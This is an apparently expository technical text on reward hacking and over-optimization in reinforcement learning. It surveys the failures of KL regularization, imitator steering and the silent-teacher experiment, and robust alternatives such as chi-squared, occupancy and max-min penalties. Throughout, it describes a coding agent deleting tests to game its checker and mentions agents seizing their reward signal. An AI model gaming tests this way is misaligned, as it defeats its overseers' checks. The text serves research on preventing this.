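Resetting the reference policy between stages helps optimization but reduces robustness. If each stage reaches its optimum, the second stage multiplies the first stage's probabilities by exp(r/λ) again, so n stages at weight λ end at the same policy as a single stage at λ/n. A coding agent that trains for five stages at λ = 10 deletes the tests 37 percent of the time, and after ten stages it does so 97 percent of the time. Each later stage keeps the same λ but penalizes distance from a policy that has already learned to delete tests. Even a fixed reference offers limited protection when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed or when the base policy imitates people but can be steered into behavior no person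 would show.

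## Where KL regularization fails

The KL divergence weights each plan by how often the agent chooses it, so a plan the agent chooses very rarely adds almost nothing, even if the base policy would choose it far less often. This is a problem when some rare plans have enormous proxy scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the average proxy reward can then grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero and true reward stays at the base policy's level.

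Their theorem applies when proxy scores under the base policy have a *heavy tail*, meaning the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows. Power laws have heavy tails and normal distributions do not.

### A policy that almost never misbehaves

Suppose plan D in the coding example now stands for many ways of tampering with the tests, each with a true value of −50. The base policy still tampers 1 percent of the time, but the proxy scores for tampering now vary. For any x of at least 10, the chance that the base policy tampers and scores above x is 1/x². Tampering then scores 20 on average, which raises the base policy's average proxy reward to 1.87.

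The agent picks a high threshold t, raises the chance of choosing a plan that scores above t from 1/t² to 50/t, and otherwise copies the base policy. Plans above the threshold score 2t on average, so they contribute 50/t × 2t = 100 to the expected proxy reward for any t. The KL divergence is roughly (50/t) · ln(50t), which shrinks as t grows.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | True reward |
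|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 101.8 | 0.49 | 50,000 | −1.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 101.9 | 0.06 | 500,000 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 101.9 | 0.0008 | 50 million | 1.17 |

At λ = 10, the last row has a gain of 100 and a penalty of less than 0.01. Replacing 50 with 500 and raising t further would give a gain of 1,000 with an equally small penalty. No best policy exists for any λ, because the normalizing sum Z in the formula for π\* is infinite. Multiplier preferences fail in the same way when losses have heavy tails.

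True reward behaves differently if its tail is light. For any function f of the agent's plans and any s > 0, the formula for π\* implies

E_π[ f ] ≤ s · KL(π ‖ π₀) + s · ln E_π₀[ exp(f/s) ].

When f has a light tail, the last term is finite for large s, and the average of f can rise only slightly if the KL divergence is tiny. When f has a heavy upper tail, that term is infinite for every s, and the inequality puts no limit on how far the average can rise.

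Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. They multiply the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then derive the token probabilities that produce this distribution. A model with a limited text length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat the rewards as heavy-tailed in effect if a heavy-tailed distribution fits them over their range and they reach large enough values.

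The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. With a fixed λ, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both keep growing, in which case true reward could grow too. They worry more about training programs that hold the KL divergence at a target. In their toy model, the agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks are. Once its average proxy reward is large, the best way for it to make the hacks more extreme while staying at the KL target is to lower the quality of its ordinary answers.

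An agent that learned only by trial and error would also have trouble reaching the table's last row, because the base policy scores above 1,000,000 only about once in a trillion attempts. Developers who check their reward logs would probably notice such a score. The danger is greater with an agent that can work out how to get an extreme score without first getting one by chance.

### Light tails and independence

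Optimization works when true reward and error are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward then grows without limit as λ approaches zero, provided it has no upper bound. For example, if both are normal with variance 1, the KL-regularized policy raises the average of each by 1/λ, so half of the proxy's gain is a gain in true reward, as in regressional Goodhart.

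Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They also show that it isn't enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Suppose this weaker assumption holds, true reward is normally distributed, and errors occur only when true reward is between −1 and 1. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre plans with large errors, so true reward stays bounded while the proxy score climbs.

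*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* examines two other kinds of dependence between true reward and error. If the two are jointly normal and true reward has the larger variance, selecting for a high proxy score still raises true reward without limit, whatever their correlation. If the error has a heavy tail and its largest values occur with low true reward, the same selection drives true reward to its minimum. Surprisingly, true reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. In the paper's example, each doubling of the proxy threshold cuts expected true reward to a quarter of its previous value for one tail, and to an eighth for a lighter one.

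### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies using two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter one from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's results for random tokens were ambiguous. They consider the Llama texts more relevant because random strings poorly represent what a base policy would write.

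Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also used an automated attack to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the model's ordinary answers, and its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail, but it found no way to gain high reward while staying close to the base policy, as the theorem describes.

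This evidence is also consistent with the KL penalty being useful in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that on an ordinary learned reward, a policy trained with the penalty performed much better than one trained without it.

But if light tails and independence prevent over-optimization, the rise and fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is dependence, because the features that inflate a reward model's score may themselves make an answer worse. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

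### If true reward has a heavy tail too

The claim that the agent gains nothing assumes that true reward has a light tail, which is disputable. Trading profits have heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues note, and the value of research ideas may too. If true reward is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence doesn't limit it any more than it limits the proxy. Average true reward could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which rare plans the agent favors.

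When true reward and error are independent, extreme proxy scores mostly reflect whichever has the heavier tail. That may be true reward, but one reason for pessimism is that hacked rewards are often very high. For example, a flawed scoring program can award a million points for something worthless. If true reward and error are not independent, we can predict little by comparing their tails, and the outcome depends on how good the plans with the largest errors are. I see no general reason to expect those plans to be good.

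Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce another misspecification. A trading agent with clipped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one if both receive the minimum reward.

### Penalties that respond to large ratios

Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence with one that penalizes large density ratios more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the *Rényi divergence* of order α:

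D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π₀(a) · ( π(a)/π₀(a) )^α.

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which a quantilizer caps. In the tampering example, the order-2 divergence is about 7.8 in every row of the table, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

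Zhang and colleagues prove that for any order above 1, a fixed budget limits the gain in proxy reward when the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but power laws like the one in the example do not.

Researchers tested Rényi penalties as an alternative to KL by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small reward model's scores, with a larger reward model standing in for true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking. Under a KL penalty, the larger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they mostly rose and leveled off. The same pattern appeared when a model learned to attack a reward model with nonsense tokens. However, all these runs used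 the same penalty weight, and the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so the Rényi penalties were at least as heavy as KL for any given policy. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

No single penalty seems to suit every prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail of the reward scores for each of 500 prompts and found that the tails varied widely. They call a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to the maximum possible score, so their result doesn't contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured. With up to 1,024 draws, KL-style weighting eventually over-optimized, while a chi-squared rule was safer but stopped improving early. Their method moves between the two according to each prompt's estimated tail, though the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws.

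### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Even with a well-behaved proxy, the KL penalty is only as good as the base policy, which is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a model and still act in ways no person would.

Suppose the programmers in the coding example never delete tests, but the imitator assigns only a two-thirds probability to the hypothesis that this is so. Under that hypothesis, they choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Under the other hypothesis, which has probability one third, they choose A and B just as often, but C with probability 0.17 and D, deleting the tests, with probability 0.03. The weighted average is exactly the base policy used so far, with C at 0.19 and D at 0.01.

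The imitation is excellent by the measure that imitation training is meant to minimize, since KL(programmers ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it. But KL(agent ‖ programmers) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does things the programmers never do. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the third divergence can be large even when the first two are small.

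The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every computable way of behaving and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. Let U be the proxy objective, E an event that has never happened before, and v any level of proxy reward below the best the agent could expect. When E first happens, there is a policy that expects to earn more than v and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, is at most Δ bits, where

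Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d.

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, h, and d is a small constant. One bit is 0.69 nats.

The proof pairs every hypothesis about the programmers with a second one that predicts the same behavior until E happens and proxy maximization afterward. The second hypothesis needs only Δ extra bits of program, to recognize E and search for a high-scoring policy, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because E has never happened, both have predicted every past action equally well. The imitator must therefore still give the proxy-maximizing behavior at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability. An agent that adopts this behavior incurs the KL penalty for switching only once, however long it then continues. It can also imitate people until E occurs and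 save its KL budget for that moment.

Cohen and colleagues base the claim that maximizing the proxy is harmful on earlier work, not on the theorem. That work includes arguments that an agent could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward signal. The theorem shows that the KL limit would have to be tight to prevent such behavior, even if the people imitated would never engage in it.

Just switching to another distance does not solve the problem either. Total variation distance adds up the changes in probability without regard to ratios, so regularizing with it makes only the actions that maximize the proxy more likely. This would be bad even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the programmers. KL regularization, unlike total variation, at least never allows an action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

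### Why more training data barely helps

The number of human demonstrations does not appear in Δ. More data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, so K(E) rises. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

The reason is that reaching any future time step T is an unprecedented event, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. After a million steps, step 10¹⁰⁰ is still in the future and takes only a few symbols to specify. No agent will run long enough to reach that step, so it poses no practical threat. But Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets, and such conditions are often easy to describe.

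### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens with real models, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, instead of a KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues did three runs with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

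With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so the agent gets steady, moderate rewards when both sides stay silent. It used most of its budget early to start this pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing added little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it achieved this silence only part of the time.

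When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of pairs and over the 10-nat agent in 85 percent. It also usually rated the base model's teacher as more complex. Doubling the conversation's length without raising the KL budget halved the KL divergence per token, but silence stayed about as common at 10 nats and became more common at 20. Developers who monitor only the per-token figure could miss the problem.

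Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers would not respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even once in 22,000 (roughly e¹⁰) conversations. If they are right, the agent's behavior is further from human behavior than its KL budget suggests. The argument is plausible, but Mixtral learned from varied text that could include broken transcripts with empty turns, in which case it may have been imitating its data faithfully. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence. The paper acknowledges that the experiment does not test whether the best policies for a proxy are generally simple, and that current models are too weak to show the full failure.

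A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that strange outputs with low KL divergence would still look strange in a high-level summary, so developers might measure the divergence between summaries, though the commenter notes that this would need testing. A comment in another thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, says that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to constrain long-term plans. A model could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to a blatant reward hack.

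### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

In the coding example, the lowest probabilities under the two hypotheses are 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.17 for C and 0 for D, so the imitator never deletes the tests (D) and asks for help the remaining 3 percent of the time. An agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can't delete them either.

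If the set of hypotheses includes the true description of the programmers, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same KL divergence of the programmers. A hypothesis stays in the set if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more likely hypotheses. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

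Nobody knows that prior weight, so a cautious designer has to set α very low, which keeps more hypotheses in the set and makes the agent ask for help more often. The requests become rarer over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and lead to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps. In a very unfamiliar situation, the hypotheses may disagree so much that the agent can only ask for help.

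The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. An ensemble of models might approximate the set, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. The method also limits how far an agent can surpass the people it learned from. Other pessimistic agents apply similar caution to models of the world rather than models of a demonstrator.

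### What a cap on the density ratio prevents

A quantilizer is immune to the heavy-tailed construction, which needs density ratios in the tens of thousands or more. It uses only the ranking of plans, so raising every score to the eighth power would not change its behavior. With q = 0.5, it tampers with the tests 2 percent of the time, however high the scores go. Tampering scores 20 on average and is worth −50, so the proxy's average error k is 0.01 × 70 = 0.7. The quantilizer's proxy reward is 2.74, so its guarantee is still 2.74 − 0.7/0.5 = 1.34, as it was when D always scored 10. However, heavy tails make k even harder to estimate, and if k is infinite there is no guarantee.

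A cap on the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the imitator's helps against steering of the imitator only if it is tight. Suppose the imitator switches to the proxy-maximizing behavior with a probability of about one in a billion (Δ = 30 bits). A KL budget of 10 nats lets the agent switch slightly more than half the time, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. A quantilizer with a cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, can switch at most once in about 49,000 attempts. A cap looser than 2³⁰ gives no protection. A moderate cap applied to each decision separately also gives none, since a ratio of 2 at every step multiplies to 2³⁰ after 30 steps.

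A cap limits how much the imitator's own mistakes grow but cannot remove them. Designers can measure the imitator's error rate in familiar situations, but the theorem concerns unfamiliar ones, where the rate may be much higher.

KL regularization depends on the base policy in the same way. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers a checker that gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts, including some that cheat. For each prompt, the optimal KL-regularized policy cheats in the same share of its accepted answers as the base policy does, whatever the penalty strength λ is. If the coding agent's checker accepts only C and D, that share is 5 percent. It would be 50 percent if the base policy deleted tests as often as it found the best fix.

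## Worst-case optimization over rewards correlated with the proxy

The theory of KL regularization offers little guidance on choosing λ. Laidlaw and colleagues derive both a penalty and its weight from the assumption that the proxy and the true objective are correlated in the situations the base policy encounters. They argue that people come up with proxies by noticing such correlations. For example, an engineer who wants good traffic flow pictures ordinary driving, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes, and so rewards average speed. A learned reward also satisfies the assumption if it predicts people's judgments well on the kind of outputs it was trained on.

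To state the assumption exactly, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Let x(s, a) be the proxy reward on this scale and y(s, a) the true reward. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

E_μ₀[ x · y ] = r, with r > 0,

where μ₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure. The formal definition of reward hacking includes this condition. Without it, an agent trained on the exact opposite of what people want would count as hacking its reward, although nobody would call that reward a proxy.

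In the coding example, the correlation is 0.51 if deleting the tests (plan D) is worth 0. Maximizing the proxy then earns 0, while the base policy earns 1.67, so the agent is reward hacking. If D is worth −50, the correlation is −0.62 and the assumption fails, even though the proxy is exactly right for 99 percent of what the base policy does. The correlation turns negative once D's value drops below about −5.5.

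However, a positive correlation does not rule out disasters. Suppose the base policy deleted tests (D) only once in 10,000 attempts and chose C in the other attempts where it now chooses D. The correlation would be 0.77, even though D would still be worth −50. Under the correlation assumption, an action can be worse if the base policy takes it less often, so a safe rule also has to limit how much more often the agent takes rare actions.

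### From correlation to a penalty

The derivation starts from x − r·y, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the base policy, its average is 0 and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². When the agent moves from μ₀ to a new occupancy measure μ, the average changes by

Σ (μ − μ₀) · (x − r·y) = Σ [ √μ₀ · (x − r·y) ] · [ (μ − μ₀)/√μ₀ ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares. Here those are √(1 − r²) and √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of μ from μ₀. Rearranging gives

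E_μ[ y ] ≥ (1/r) · ( E_μ[ x ] − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

The left side is the agent's gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. To compute the right side, the agent needs to know r but not the true objective. Maximizing the right side is the same as maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A more strongly correlated proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty.

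If the right side is positive for a policy, that policy is certain to beat the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some environments the right side is not positive for any policy, even though some policy does beat the base policy. In their counterexamples, much of the proxy's variation comes from states the agent cannot influence.

That obstacle does not arise in a single decision like the coding example. Suppose the agent multiplies each base probability by 1 + εx, for some small ε. It then gains E_μ₀[ (1 + εx) · y ] = εr in true reward, which is positive for every r-correlated proxy. A KL-regularized agent with a large λ makes nearly the same adjustment. That is why a weakly optimized KL agent slightly improved on the base policy when D was worth 0, but never improved on it when D was worth −50.

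### Why states matter as well as actions

A penalty on action probabilities alone cannot provide this kind of guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for KL, chi-squared and a wide family of related divergences, however the designers scale them. In their counterexample, an agent can move from a good state to a bad state that it can never leave, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy that moves with a probability of 1 percent per step spends about half its discounted time in each state. A policy that moves with a probability of 2 percent spends about twice as much discounted time in the bad state as in the good one, but the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the good state is only 0.004 nats. As the discount factor approaches 1, both probabilities of moving shrink toward zero, so the difference in actions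 vanishes, but the difference in time spent remains.

For a language model writing a single answer, penalizing actions is enough. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the divergence between token choices summed over the answer. Agents that use tools or hold long conversations do not meet this condition, because their environment can respond unpredictably.

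### Five environments

An agent in a large environment cannot compute its occupancy measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell whether a state and action came from the new policy or the base policy. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio. At each step, their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts an amount proportional to the estimated ratio from the proxy reward.

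They compared penalties in five environments: the traffic and insulin simulators, a pandemic simulator, a chat model and a small tomato garden. The pandemic agent sets lockdown rules under a proxy that omits their political cost. The chat model's proxy is a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward. In the garden, a robot earns true reward for watering tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best weight for each penalty.

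| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
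| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made the larger difference in the insulin simulator, where action penalties did not improve on the base policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared mattered most in the tomato garden. For chat, the advantage of chi-squared is 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so that result is weak evidence. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone, so chi-squared was not always better.

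Choosing the best weight for each penalty required the true reward, which designers don't have. Occupancy and chi-squared penalties also worked well over a wider range of weights, which may matter more to designers.

### The exact worst case

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is safe but loose, because it can be lower than the true reward under every objective that fits the assumption. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead solves the max-min problem exactly. Its uncertainty set contains every reward with correlation r to the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the base policy. Changing the mean or standard deviation shifts or rescales the result without affecting which policy is best, so both can be set to convenient values.

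The agent's expected reward depends on μ, while the constraints on the adversary depend on μ₀. A change of measure puts both in the same terms. If L = μ/μ₀ is the density ratio, then E_μ[ y ] = E_μ₀[ L · y ], and the adversary's problem is

min over y of E_μ₀[ L · y ], where E_μ₀[ y ] = 0, E_μ₀[ y² ] = 1 and E_μ₀[ x · y ] = r.

Liu and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but the answer also has a geometric explanation. The correlation constraint fixes how much of y lies along the proxy. What remains has length √(1 − r²), and the adversary can point it in any direction unrelated to the proxy. The most harmful direction is the exact opposite of the part of L that the proxy does not explain. With m = E_μ[ x ] as the agent's average proxy reward, the worst reward is

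y\*(s, a) = r · x − √(1 − r²) · ( L − 1 − m · x ) / √( χ² − m² ).

The adversary therefore lowers the reward of whatever the agent does more often than its proxy scores would justify. Putting y\* back into the objective gives the agent's problem:

max over μ of r · m − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − m² ).

Unlike the ORPO penalty, this one subtracts m² from the divergence, so it penalizes only the part of an agent's movement away from the base policy that is not directly proportional to the proxy.

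The ratio c = m/√χ² is the correlation, under the base policy, between the density ratio and the proxy. The worst case is better than the base policy exactly when c is positive and c² + r² > 1. The looser bound is positive under the same condition, so the two methods identify the same policies as certain to improve on the base policy, but differ in how much improvement they guarantee.

With r = 0.51, c must be above 0.86. The following table converts both guarantees back to the coding example's units, using the mean and standard deviation of true reward when D is worth 0.

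| Policy | Chance of D | Looser bound | Exact worst case | Truth if D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 2% | 1.39 | 1.45 | 2.34 |
| Always C | 0% | 0.61 | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| Always D | 100% | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Best by the looser bound | 17% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 2.22 |
| Best by the exact worst case | 12% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.26 |

If an agent always deletes the tests, the worst reward the adversary can choose is the objective under which D is worth 0. The KL adversary's set excluded that objective.

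The max-min agent never chooses A, and chooses B 39 percent of the time, C 49 percent and D 12 percent. Always choosing C would earn more, but its worst-case reward is low because, with a correlation of 0.51, the proxy can be badly wrong about C.

The max-min agent deletes the tests far more often than the base policy does, relying on the correlation to keep that worthwhile. If D is actually worth −50, the max-min agent earns −3.58 and the agent that maximizes the looser bound earns −6.09, both worse than the base policy's 1.17.

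### Rewards built from known features

Many of the rewards that correlate with the proxy are ones nobody would want. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a narrower version, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. For traffic, the features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The adversary can choose only the weights, within the same limits on correlation, mean and variance.

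The algorithm rescales and recombines the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance under the base policy. Each worst-case weight then has its own simple formula, which sets negative values to zero. The algorithm finds the remaining Lagrange multipliers numerically and trains the policy against the resulting reward.

Designers can read the adversary's weights to see where a policy is vulnerable. In the traffic simulator, the adversary put most of the weight on vehicle spacing and speed when it faced the policy from this linear version. But the protection depends on having the right features. When the adversary could use only the proxy's features, the linear pandemic policy's worst-case reward was 0.65 standard deviations above the base policy. When it could also use political cost, which the proxy omits, the worst-case reward fell to 0.17 standard deviations below the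 base policy.

### Results of the max-min algorithm

Liu and colleagues tested their method in versions of the same five environments. The worst-case columns below are measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average and exclude states and actions the base policy never visited.

| Environment | Base policy, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
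|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chat | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies had much better worst cases in most environments, but ORPO earned more true reward in traffic, tomatoes and chat, partly because Liu and colleagues ran ORPO with a penalty weight chosen for its true reward. The linear version earned −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic simulator, the best pandemic result of any method they tested.

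For chat, Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble that averaged five small reward models. It reached the highest proxy reward, but its true reward was only 16.12, a gain of 0.15 over the base policy, compared with gains of 0.35 for max-min and 0.54 for ORPO. They suggest that better reward models could still help by giving their method a stronger proxy.

Every worst case in the table is negative, which weakens the claim of robustness. Copying the base policy has a worst case of exactly 0, so all the trained policies did worse than the base policy by the measure the algorithm tries to maximize. The method did reduce the possible damage compared with ORPO. In the linear version, the traffic and pandemic policies had positive worst cases against rewards built from the proxy's own features.

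ORPO's results depend heavily on how long its discriminator is trained. The original code trained it so little that its loss barely changed. When Liu and colleagues trained it for longer, ORPO's worst-case performance improved in every environment they tested, and ORPO visited fewer states that the base policy never reaches. But its true reward fell from −666 to −799 in the traffic environment and from 9.10 to 7.96 in the tomato environment. A more accurate penalty can therefore reduce true reward when the actual objective is milder than the worst case.

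### Choosing r

Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r when the correlation is unknown. They acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful, since each r defines a different set of rewards. They trained policies at nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The selected values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

In theory, setting r too low is safe. If a policy earns more proxy reward than the base policy, its guarantee can only rise when the actual correlation is higher than r. But in the experiments, low values often did badly. At r = 0.1, the tomato robot earned 0.13, compared with the base policy's 5.96, and the insulin policy's true reward was about twice as bad as the base policy's. Across the four environments other than chat, only 13 of the 36 max-min settings beat the base policy. Liu and colleagues attribute the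 poor results at low r to excessive caution, but a cautious agent should stay near the base policy rather than fall far below it. Errors in the estimated density ratios are a more likely cause, because a low r gives the penalty more weight.

ORPO has a similar problem. With the theorem's penalty weight, the tomato robot earned less than 1 at every value of r. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its lower bound on the gain can be negative, but designers can't just plug in r and expect a safe policy.

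Designers could estimate r by checking the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behavior. Liu and colleagues suggest computing a confidence interval for r and using its lower end. But a small sample may contain no deletion, the same problem designers face when they estimate a quantilizer's k. In that case, because the proxy is right about everything else in the coding example, the estimate of r would be exactly 1 and the usual confidence interval would have no width. The penalty would then vanish, and the agent would delete the tests every time. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimizing the largest regret over possible values of r, but they have not yet tested this.

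### States the base policy never visits

The correlation does not constrain rewards for states and actions that the base policy never reaches. The adversary can make those rewards arbitrarily low, so any policy that reaches such states or actions has a worst case of minus infinity. The max-min agent therefore avoids both unfamiliar disasters and unfamiliar improvements. For example, it will not attempt a repair that no programmer has ever attempted.

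That protection is less reliable in practice, because the agent has to recognize an unfamiliar state. Liu and colleagues treated a state and action as unvisited when the discriminator's output became infinite. By this test, ORPO spent about 0.04 percent of its time in such states in the traffic simulator, and the max-min policy spent none. The test detected no unvisited states for any policy in the pandemic or insulin simulators, but Liu and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have missed them.

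### Learning from preferences and choosing among samples

Chi-squared penalties also help when an agent learns from a fixed set of human comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, modify *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula for the best KL-regularized policy, under which the reward of an action equals λ · ln(π/π₀) plus a constant. It adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which answers people preferred. If the penalty is the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence, the implied reward becomes

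λ · ( π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀) ) + constant.

Switching from the KL penalty to the combined penalty takes one line of code. A rare answer then needs a much larger reward to become common. Raising an answer's density ratio from 1 to 100 requires an extra reward of 4.6λ under KL and 103.6λ under the combined penalty.

For the coding agent at λ = 1, the combined penalty reduces the chance of deleting the tests from 96.8 to 7.1 percent. Part of that reduction comes from a heavier penalty. A KL agent with λ raised to about 4.1 would delete the tests as often as the agent with the combined penalty. But if D is worth 0, the KL agent would earn 1.71, while the agent with the combined penalty would earn 1.86 because it shifts more probability from A to C.

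Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons their method needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's *coverage*, the average density ratio under the policy, which equals χ² + 1. Coverage is 5.3 for always choosing C and 100 for always choosing D. Methods without this kind of caution may need enough data for whichever available policy has the highest coverage, which here is always choosing D.

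The theorem concerns errors from limited data. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so enough comparisons would reveal that reward. But if annotators like clean test reports and don't notice the missing tests, more comparisons will teach the agent the wrong objective more precisely. The guarantee also requires a single underlying reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences, which may be circular, although a self-play version of their method has a weaker guarantee.

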